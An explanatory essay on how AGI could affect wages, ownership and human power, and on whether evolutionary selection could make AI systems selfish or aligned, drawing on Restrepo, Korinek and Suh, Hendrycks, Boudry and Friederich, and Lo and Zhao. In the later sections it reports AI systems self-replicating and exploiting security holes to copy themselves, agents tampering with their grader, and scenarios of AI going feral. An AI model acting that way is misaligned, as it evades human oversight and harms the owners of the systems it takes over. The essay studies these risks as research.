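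Restrepo (2025) extends this reasoning to a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Where people and AI do the same work, wages then settle at the value of the compute that would replace the worker. In the example, replacing an hour of the person's work takes a tenth of an hour of compute, which is worth $5 at the higher price.

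Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, although people may work alongside it.

AI could work in every bottleneck even though comparative advantage might lead us to expect that it would leave some entirely to people. If only people produced energy, the supply would be limited to what the workforce could produce while the rest of the economy grew. Energy would become so valuable that it would be worth using some compute to produce it. This is consistent with the theory of trade, in which a large country that trades with a small one may go on making both goods.

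People may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo thinks most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, though Restrepo presents this only as a possibility. But employers would leave this work to people because people do it for less than the compute would cost, so its wages have a ceiling too.

With wages capped and compute still growing, labour's share of income falls towards zero. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the future Restrepo describes, living standards would barely change.

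### Will compute stay scarce?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that two well-tested economic principles lead to opposite answers. When a population grows, people find valuable new work for the extra workers, so wages don't fall. If AGI is like extra workers, compute will stay expensive and people will keep a well-paid niche. But when demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and the price falls. If AGI is like a manufactured product, compute will become cheap, and people who compete with AGI may not earn enough to eat.

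In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), Byrnes objects that people tend to pick one principle and ignore the other. The price of compute depends on whether new uses for it or new factories appear faster. Byrnes expects both to expand so quickly that the economy would grow by far more than 100% a year, which contradicts a third principle, that economies don't grow that fast. Byrnes also guesses that running an AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour, based on how much calculation a brain does. If so, a person who is no better than the AGI could earn no more than that once factories catch up with demand.

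Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* predicts that compute will stay scarce, because people find more uses for it as it gets cheaper and because chipmakers are running out of room to shrink transistors. It calculates that transistor density can improve only another 140-fold. But it adds that costs have fallen more than 140-fold in the past two years. Much of that saving must have come from something other than smaller transistors.

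Better software is likely to keep making AI cheaper, even if progress in chips slows. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), estimates that improved algorithms for language models were worth as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, while more efficient hardware contributed only a 45-fold gain. Thompson and colleagues note that algorithms, like hardware, have limits.

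They still think automation could be slow. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision systems can already do, which estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Halving a cost every year for twenty years divides it by about a million, so the estimate can only hold for tasks that are extremely expensive to automate now. They also cite the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI score in 2025 was 16%, compared with an average of 62% for people. Later models have scored far higher, so this example is out of date.

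Restrepo's own figures suggest that compute is still scarce. By his estimate, all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ calculations per second and one brain can perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the computers could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching all eight billion human brains would take at least 80,000 times as much compute. This comparison is only a loose guide to wages, because an AI system doesn't need as much compute as a whole brain to answer a complaint.

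### Why wages could rise and then collapse

AI can also raise wages by increasing the value of tasks it can't do. Economists call these tasks complements. If AI makes it cheap to design houses, for example, more people may want a house built, and bricklayers can charge more.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which all tasks are complements and machines learn to do more and more of them. Let s be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of machinery per worker and A general productivity. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the wage is

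A(1 − s)² / (s²/K + (1 − s)²)²

Their simulations start with A = 0.5 and K = 4.6. Keeping those values fixed gives the following wages.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.94 |
| 60% | 1.41 |
| 70% | 1.17 |
| 80% | 0.62 |
| 82% or more | 0.50 |

Wages nearly triple and then fall back to their starting level, even though people still have 18% of the tasks to themselves. The formula stops applying at that point, where s = K/(1 + K). Beyond it, the remaining tasks can't occupy everyone, so some workers have to compete directly with machines.

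More machinery raises wages because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise indefinitely. When they take over every task within 20 years, wages collapse before the last task is gone, however much people save and invest. If AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of hard ones, wages collapse and then start to recover after about nine years. *AI Behavioral Science*, a draft from November 2026, still treats the effect on wages as an open question that depends on where AI displaces workers, where employers need more of them, and how the effects spread.

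Restrepo proves that total wages in an AGI economy can't be lower than they were before AGI, which seems to contradict the collapse. In the proof, some workers could be sent to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them there would increase total output, so a competitive economy would already have moved them.

The two results are compatible because they compare wages with different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, and in the table, too, the wage after the collapse is no lower than the wage with no automation. But Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines already doing 61% of tasks, and the wage then falls from about 1.40 to 0.50, a loss of nearly two thirds. Thompson and colleagues also criticize the starting point of Restrepo's guarantee, since today's workers already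 benefit from partial automation. The guarantee also covers only the total, so many individuals could lose.

The argument that a zone without AI would protect wages can fail altogether if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete for them. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, but that is little help to workers who own no land. Unlike scarce compute, which protects wages, scarce land erodes them. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource that receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in their slowest scenario.

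### Customers who want a person

The price of compute limits a wage only if customers will accept the AI's work instead, and some won't. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, yet Susskind notes that chess is more popular than it has been for decades, because people enjoy watching other people play. Customers may also want something made by hand, or comfort from someone who can feel what they are feeling. Some people may think it wrong for a machine to sentence a criminal. Korinek and Suh call such roles "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even if AI could do everything.

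Services that have to come from people could pay well even as a small part of the economy. Suppose workers receive 60% of all income today. If the economy grew thirtyfold and customers spent only 5% of their income on these services, workers would earn two and a half times as much in total as they do now.

It is harder to judge how many services have to come from people. Restrepo doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were far better and always available. Thompson and colleagues reply that no amount of compute can replace an athlete, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Both seem right about their own example. Patients care about the result of therapy, and Susskind expects preferences for human work to weaken as AI's results improve. People might even come to prefer art made by AI.

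In a discussion below the trilemma essay, Byrnes raises a different objection, that if people earn money only by serving other people, their wealth shrinks whenever they buy something from AI. Suppose a town has $1 million in savings and each year spends 30% of its money on AI products from companies owned elsewhere and the rest on its own barbers and musicians. After ten years it would have about $28,000 left. The town would need income from outside, such as shares in AI companies or payments from the government.

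People can't count on being needed as customers either. When a reader of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) objected that only people consume things for their own sake, Byrnes answered that AI systems could create demand by pursuing large projects, much as Jeff Bezos spends money on rockets. In the essay, Byrnes mainly criticizes economists for treating AI as equipment that makes workers more productive, when AGI could also replace those workers. This criticism applies to some forecasts, but not to Restrepo or to Korinek and Suh, who all consider AI that can do every job.

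### The horse comparison

Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines replaced. The United States had about 25 million farm horses and mules in 1920 but about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over most of their work. A horse could still pull a plough in 1960, but its labour was often worth less than the cost of its feed and stable, which is equivalent to a wage below subsistence. Farmers, who decided whether to keep horses, therefore bred fewer of them.

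In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) expects people to avoid the fate of horses, which tractors replaced. Tabarrok gives three reasons: people and AI are imperfect substitutes, so they can specialise and trade; people can keep inventing ways to work with machines; and people own the wealth that AI creates. The first two reasons get weaker as AI improves. A farmhand could learn to drive a tractor, which a horse could not, but an AGI could learn to drive it too.

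Ownership is a stronger reason why people might fare better than horses did, because it can support people who have no useful work. Horses owned nothing and couldn't vote. If they had owned the tractor companies, they would have become rich when tractors replaced them. The horse comparison is therefore a reasonable warning about wages, but a poor guide to whether people could survive without wages.

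### Living on ownership and transfers

In the long run Restrepo describes, nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. People with shares in it could live well without working, but those with only their skills would have nothing that grows with the economy. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns.

Such payments could be affordable. If average income is $50,000 and the economy grows thirtyfold, average income would rise to $1.5 million, and a 2% tax shared equally would give everyone $30,000. This would take about 21 years at 18% annual growth, the rate Korinek and Suh's model economy reaches after wages collapse. Slowing automation enough to maximise wage growth would cost far more, since Korinek and Suh find that it would eventually sacrifice almost all the output the economy could have produced. But slowing automation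 would keep people's work necessary, which a universal income would not.

This matters if governments look after people partly because they need them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore urges governments to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, while they still have an incentive to care about their citizens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings, saying that most people in such oil states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. They are better evidence that a government can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say.

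Thompson and colleagues worry instead that if the shareholders of AI companies became rich enough to dominate politics, they could block the transfers everyone else depended on.

### If nobody needs the owners

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that ownership or transfers would protect people for long. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025.

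If states no longer needed people to work or fight, people would depend on payments from a limited fund. One group's gain would then be another's loss, which isn't the case when people create their own wealth. Citizens would have a reason to argue that other people's way of life deserved less support, and the government would have to decide between them. Perhaps 30% or 40% of the population would also have time to protest all day. Governments have had to let people move about freely because they needed workers. Duvenaud expects them to restrict protest once that need is gone, since a state that tolerated so much of it might collapse.

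Duvenaud thinks owners would be vulnerable too. The English aristocracy owned the land and knew the people building the new industries, yet it missed most of the wealth of the industrial revolution. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. People who owned an AI economy but neither ran nor understood it would similarly depend on others to respect their claims.

The aristocracy is weaker evidence for this than the monarchy. Aristocrats fell behind partly because they owned land while the growth was in factories, so their case may only show the danger of owning the wrong kind of asset. Shareholders in AI companies own part of the industry that is growing. Kings, however, lost control of the state, and with it the power to enforce their claims.

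Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't collect a small share of the wealth forever. Keeping them alive might cost very little, and they could campaign together for a larger fund instead of fighting over a fixed one. Duvenaud expects the greater danger to come later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy runs short. A government might then consider it criminally wasteful for a family to live on an acre of land that could support millions of digital minds.

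In the complaints example, compute had more valuable uses, which raised the person's wage from $0.20 to $5. Here the land has more valuable uses, which raises the price of living on it. A family that rents its acre would have to leave, while one that owns it could stay or sell it for a lot of money, as long as the courts still stopped anyone from taking it.

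## Does it matter that people build and choose AI systems?

A fire ant colony can produce more queens without anyone's approval, whereas AI systems spread when developers pay to train them, companies buy them, and managers put them to work. This seems to give people a large advantage over native ants, because people could stop supporting any AI system that harmed them. How much this advantage helps depends on what the people making these decisions want and whether competition leaves them free to choose it.

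### Selection without a plan

Hendrycks thinks human decisions will do little to prevent natural selection from acting on AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. These conditions don't require DNA, so they can also apply to ideas, products and software.

AI seems to meet the conditions for natural selection. Armies, companies and private users want different systems, which produces variation. Developers often build a new system by modifying an old one, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Customers adopt some systems far more than others. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an earlier example. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to avoid, but it became slow and incompatible with many websites, and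 people stopped using it. Its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

The argument becomes worrying because selection favours whatever spreads best, even if it harms others. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. In Hendrycks's AI example, some companies tell their systems not to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of system has more options, and if it earns more as a result, other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls such a system selfish, meaning that its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends harm.

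Hendrycks also expects selection to work quickly, because many generations of AI could pass within one human lifetime. But a small advantage can still take many generations to spread. If a type of system starts as 1% of the population and spreads 5% faster than the rest in each generation, it takes about 94 generations to reach half. With a new generation every three months, that would take more than 23 years.

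### Dogs, cats and poisonous potatoes

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from mating. Selection under these conditions therefore doesn't necessarily produce selfish creatures, because the result also depends on who or what does the selecting.

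Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich accept that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it determines which traits spread.

Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. AI agents now do some of the research that leads to their successors, but people still decide which models a company trains and sells.

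Boudry and Friederich add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the most Darwinian cases, small accidental changes build up along separate lines of descent. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from their rivals, so the usual lessons about selection may apply only weakly.

But domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how efficiently they kill. Breeding can also produce unwanted traits. Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

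*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Unwanted results are central to their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), which argues that even breeding can go wrong, because developers have to judge a complex system by its behaviour and can miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in every 100,000 uses. Developers who test it 10,000 times have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If customers then use it a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

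Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". Boudry takes the danger seriously, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, both in computers and in nature. The two sides disagree mainly about how close this danger is. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes submitting a commentary against *Evolvable AI*, and Müller and colleagues quote the commentary as calling their assessment "overstated".

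Müller and colleagues respond that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security holes in other computers. These experiments are good evidence that AI systems can escape, but escape is only an early stage of an invasion. A feral population would also have to keep finding computing power and avoid removal, and natural selection could shape it only if it passed on useful differences for many generations. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying so far is not a result of evolution.

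In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators, who need a measurable threshold for stricter controls. One possible measure is how long a group of AI agents would keep growing if nobody paid for it, which is the ecologists' test for establishment.

### Obedient to whom?

Domestication protects the breeder's interests but does little for anyone else. Boudry and Friederich mention that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of all mammals. Cows gained their share because farmers cleared land for them, not because they were selfish. Bison and other wild mammals lost that land, and the cows' obedience to the farmers did not protect these animals.

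An AI system could displace people in the same way while doing what its owner wants. Hendrycks says that when an AI system automates a task and leaves somebody jobless, this is often selfish behaviour without any intent. Boudry and Friederich would presumably see a well-trained system serving its buyer. The worker loses the job under either description. Showing that AI is domesticated isn't enough to refute gradual disempowerment, because it can happen without AI going feral.

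Owners may also have less choice than a dog breeder. Hendrycks, like Kulveit and colleagues, expects rivals to overtake any company or government that refuses to hand decisions to AI.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition often makes technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and legal settlements after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards. They argue that the effect of competition depends on whether customers, regulators and courts reward safety.

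Aviation is a good precedent for preventing AI systems from crashing, but a poor one for preventing them from taking people's roles. Airline passengers die if their plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a safer airline. When a company buys AI to replace its clerks, the company is the customer, and it usually benefits from the replacement. Consumer choice therefore can't protect the clerks as it protected passengers, and they would need laws or customers who cared about them.

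Competition between countries is harder to regulate. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* imagines two countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to meeting its people's every need. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful and may eventually take over its neighbour. If the two start with equal output and grow by 5% and 8% a year, the faster one will produce about four times as much as its neighbour after 50 years. The example shows why a country might neglect its people, but more output does not by itself make a country able or willing to conquer another. Small countries already live beside much larger ones, and allies or nuclear weapons can deter conquest.

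### Could helping people help AI spread?

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this idea with a mathematical model and finds that dependence isn't enough. If an AI lineage helps people and people then support all AI systems equally, its competitors get the same support without the burden of helping, so selection will favour them.

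An AI system benefits from helping people only if people favour the systems that help them. Lo and Zhao focus on the aftermath of a failure that hits many copies of an AI system at once, when this could matter a great deal.

The individuals in Lo and Zhao's model are AI instances. Each instance is a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. A lineage is a group of instances that inherit the same pattern of behaviour, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, an instance can spend some of its resources on a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or use them all to produce more instances, which they call self-directed behaviour.

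AI instances share software, data and hardware, so a fault or power failure can stop them all at once. People then restore some of them. A lineage that never helps people grows fastest in normal times, but people may do little to restore it after a failure.

Suppose a failure happens once in 50 generations and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. People restore only the instances that helped, and no instance can restore itself. The table compares lineages with different shares of aligned instances.

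| Aligned share | Instances left out of 100 after a failure | Growth factor in a normal generation, relative to no alignment | Size after 49 normal generations and one failure, relative to full alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | Extinct |
| 20% | 20 | 98% | 13 times as large |
| 50% | 50 | 95% | 7 times as large |
| 100% | 100 | 90% | 1 |

The 20% lineage does best because it gives up a little growth in normal times but keeps enough instances to recover. No AI system has to understand this or care about people, because lineages that happen to have a suitable mixture end up larger than the others.

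### The formula

The model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | The share of a lineage's instances that are aligned |
| p | The chance of a shared failure in any one generation |
| c | The share of an instance's resources that helping people costs |
| s | The chance that people restore an aligned instance after a failure; for a self-directed instance, the chance is 1 − s |
| r | 2s − 1, the difference between those two chances |
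| h_H | The number of instances that human help adds for each instance people restore |
| h_A | The number of instances that each instance leaves after a failure without human help |
| m | The number of instances that each self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation |

Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so Lo and Zhao compare lineages by the average logarithm of their growth:

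p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

The part multiplied by p covers generations with a failure, when a higher f helps. The part multiplied by 1 − p covers normal generations, when a higher f costs growth. The best share is where a further increase in f would gain as much from the first part as it lost from the second. If people give no rewards in normal times and s is above 1/2, that share is

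f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

Selection favours zero alignment if the result is below 0 and full alignment if it is above 1. The result does not depend on the normal growth rate m.

The term p/c measures the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are more common and falls when helping takes more resources. The next term subtracts the effect of people's mistakes, since a self-directed instance that people restore by mistake gets the insurance without helping. The last term subtracts the effect of self-repair, because a lineage that can restart itself needs less insurance.

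With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the formula gives the following results.

| Accuracy of human help, s | Self-repair relative to human repair, h_A/h_H | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

A 10% error rate removes more than half of the alignment, as does AI self-repair at a little over a tenth of human capacity, and the two together remove all of it. Alignment vanishes once accuracy (s) falls to about 0.855 if AI systems can't repair themselves, or once self-repair reaches about 0.204 of human capacity if accuracy is perfect. AI systems could therefore lose their evolutionary reason to help people while people were still about five times as good at repairing them as the systems were themselves.

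Accuracy would be hard to achieve. If people intend to restore the right instances 95% of the time but misjudge one instance in ten, s is 0.86 and the favoured share is only about 1%. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Judging whether an AI system has really helped may be much harder than checking whether it finished a task.

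People might also stop checking AI systems. Checking takes effort, but everyone benefits if the systems behave well, so each person would prefer someone else to do it. Lo and Zhao show that when everyone shares the benefits equally, selection eliminates the people who check.

Even without better technology, a growing AI population could become less dependent on human help. If people have a fixed capacity for repairs and the number of AI instances grows tenfold, each instance gets a tenth as much help. Self-repair that equaled 3% of human repair capacity before the growth would equal 30% after it, which is above the limit of 20.4%.

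### How realistic is the model?

The calculations above leave out rewards in normal times, but people reward useful AI systems every day by paying for them. In the model, a reward worth 10% of an instance's normal output is enough to favour full alignment when c is 0.1, provided that only aligned instances receive it. So 0.20 is a minimum for an otherwise identical case with rewards. But customers usually pay for what helps them, and a company may reward a system for cutting its wage bill, which doesn't help the displaced workers.

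The model also assumes that instances in a lineage act independently, but copies of one AI model may make the same choice because they share the same training. Lo and Zhao examine the extreme case in which all copies do. A mixture then gives no insurance in any single generation, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same values for p and c and perfect targeting, full alignment survives only if self-repair is below about 0.6% of human capacity. The result for independent instances therefore seems sensitive to the independence assumption.

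Failures are another source of uncertainty. Lo and Zhao say no recorded events match their definition of a shared failure, so the value of p is a guess. Developers also keep backups, and today they restore their own products for commercial reasons, whether or not the public has benefited.

Selection could also be slow. In three examples that Lo and Zhao simulated, a lineage population took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to the favoured share, even though selection was acting throughout. People would have redesigned the systems many times by then.

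Lo and Zhao's most doubtful assumption is that aligned activity raises the human population's growth rate, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. They do not derive these effects from evidence about births, deaths or living standards, and they acknowledge that they are hard to estimate.

Yet the model's conclusions about human survival depend heavily on them. If the influence of AI can grow without limit, and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population survives only if the aligned share exceeds

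harm / (benefit + harm)

where both effects are measured per unit of AI activity. Take the case with perfect targeting and self-repair at a tenth of human capacity, where the favoured share is 0.10. If the harm is a tenth of the benefit, people need a share of 0.09 and survive. If the harm is a fifth of the benefit, they need 0.17 and die out. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth, or whether either is.

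Population growth is also a poor measure of how people are doing. Birth rates fell in many countries as living standards rose, so an AI system that made people richer might lead them to have fewer children. Under the model, this would be harm. The model also doesn't cover relative disempowerment, because people can lose influence while their numbers stay the same.

To see how much their assumptions matter, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. Only 2.4% of the combinations gave a favoured share high enough for people. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal output raised this to 36.4%. These percentages don't estimate humanity's chances, because nobody knows how likely the values are. But the large difference between them suggests that rewarding good behaviour every day would do more than helping only after disasters.

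Lo and Zhao also find that direct human control can favour aligned AI, but that the effect may not outlast the control.

### Mutualism and dependence

Two species can also benefit each other, which ecologists call mutualism. Bees, for example, feed on nectar and carry pollen from flower to flower. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, mutualism makes a_IN and a_NI negative, because each species speeds up the other's growth. If the coefficients in the earlier example of coexistence were −0.5 and −0.4 instead of 0.5 and 0.4, the incumbent population would settle at 1.88 instead of 0.63, and the newcomer population at 1.75 instead of 0.75.

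People and AI might have such a relationship if AI systems made people more productive and people supplied the systems with data, electricity and repairs. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes that this would depend on incentives, feedback and governance, rather than assuming either harmony or domination. In its simulations, the strength of the mutual benefit affects coexistence and domination more than anything else, which is a reason to ask what would keep the benefit mutual.

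Lo and Zhao's model suggests that AI's dependence on people could help protect humanity. If AI systems can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population leaves fewer people to restore them. More AI systems are then lost after each failure, their influence declines, and the human population recovers, so AI can't drive people to extinction in this version.

The protection disappears if AI can grow without human help. In one set of 1,000 simulations, every run began with the same populations and parameters, and only the timing and number of failures varied. In 52% of the runs, the aligned share rose high enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. In one of these, five failures during the first human generation slowed AI's growth for long enough for that to happen. In another run, only one failure occurred in that period, AI grew faster, and the human population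 declined towards zero. The 52% figure depends on invented values, but the example shows how a relationship can benefit both sides at first and still end badly for one of them.

People might meanwhile become more dependent on AI. *Pan-Evo* suggests that natural selection could remove brain functions that AI makes unnecessary, though perhaps only over thousands of generations. Skills can disappear much sooner. For example, someone who has always used AI to translate a language may never learn it.

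Lo and Zhao calculate what share of people natural selection would keep independent of AI if those who relied on it had no children whenever it failed. The share equals the chance of an AI failure in a human generation divided by the reproductive disadvantage of staying independent. If the disadvantage is 30% and the chance of failure is 10%, a third of people stay independent. If the chance of failure falls to 3%, only a tenth do. The biological scenario is far-fetched, but hospitals face a similar choice about whether to keep training staff to work without computers. The more reliable the computers are, the harder it is to justify the training, and the less prepared the hospital will be for a rare failure.

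The partnership might be more stable if the two sides succeeded or failed together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how people and AI could become a single unit of evolution. Parents would pass the algorithms on their AI devices to their children's devices. An AI system would then spread only if the family it served had descendants, so selection would favour systems that helped the family.

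Today's commercial systems have much weaker ties to their users. A developer can replace one customer with another, and a model can spread through companies that employ fewer people every year. Even with Rainey's inherited devices, an AI system might help its own family by harming others.

### Power over other people

If AI systems do what their owners want, displacement may leave some people with far more power than before. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this much more likely than everyone losing power together. Most people could lose their wages and their influence on the state, but the owners of AI systems would still earn income from them. Scientific American similarly expects companies with human owners and machine workforces to cause extreme inequality.

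*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how competition would remove the people at the top. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the countries where they operate. If their AI systems are truthful, these people can ask them whether they are about to lose control. They also deal with the same rivals repeatedly, so each has a reason to keep agreements if the others could punish a breach. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend. That figure is a personal judgement, but the essay raises a serious question. Kulveit and colleagues explain how the people at the top would lose power less fully than they explain how ordinary people would lose influence.

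The essay also makes the best case it can for the opposite view. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds more adapt their models for customers. People who give AI more freedom get ahead of their neighbours. They then adopt beliefs that justify doing so, for example that AI deserves to pursue its own projects or that nothing beyond the next 20 years matters. They prefer AI systems that play down the danger. People who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their influence shrinks.

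In this story, everyone who goes along can feel successful while humanity's position weakens. Suppose a woman's share of the wealth humans hold doubles from 1% to 2%, while humans' share of the world's wealth falls from 90% to 30%. She has overtaken many of her neighbours, but her share of the world's wealth has fallen from 0.9% to 0.6%.

A small group of owners is more likely than a large one to keep AI under human control, but everyone else would then depend on that group. Suppose an agreement to keep people in control fails if any party breaks it, and each party independently has a 5% chance of doing so in a given decade. The agreement has an 86% chance of lasting the decade with three parties, but only a 36% chance with 20.

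Losing power to AI and losing it to the owners of AI might at first feel much the same to everyone else, since they would lose their jobs and bargaining power either way. But human owners, like the factory owners who overtook the aristocracy, have the same physical needs as other people, and they may have relatives or fellow citizens they want to protect. They can also be cruel in ways that a system with no interest in people would not be.

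The two dangers may also call for opposite remedies. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". This could prevent AI from going feral, but whoever held that control could decide which companies, armies and governments had AI. Dividing control among several countries or institutions would make it harder to abuse, but would also increase the number of parties that might let AI escape.
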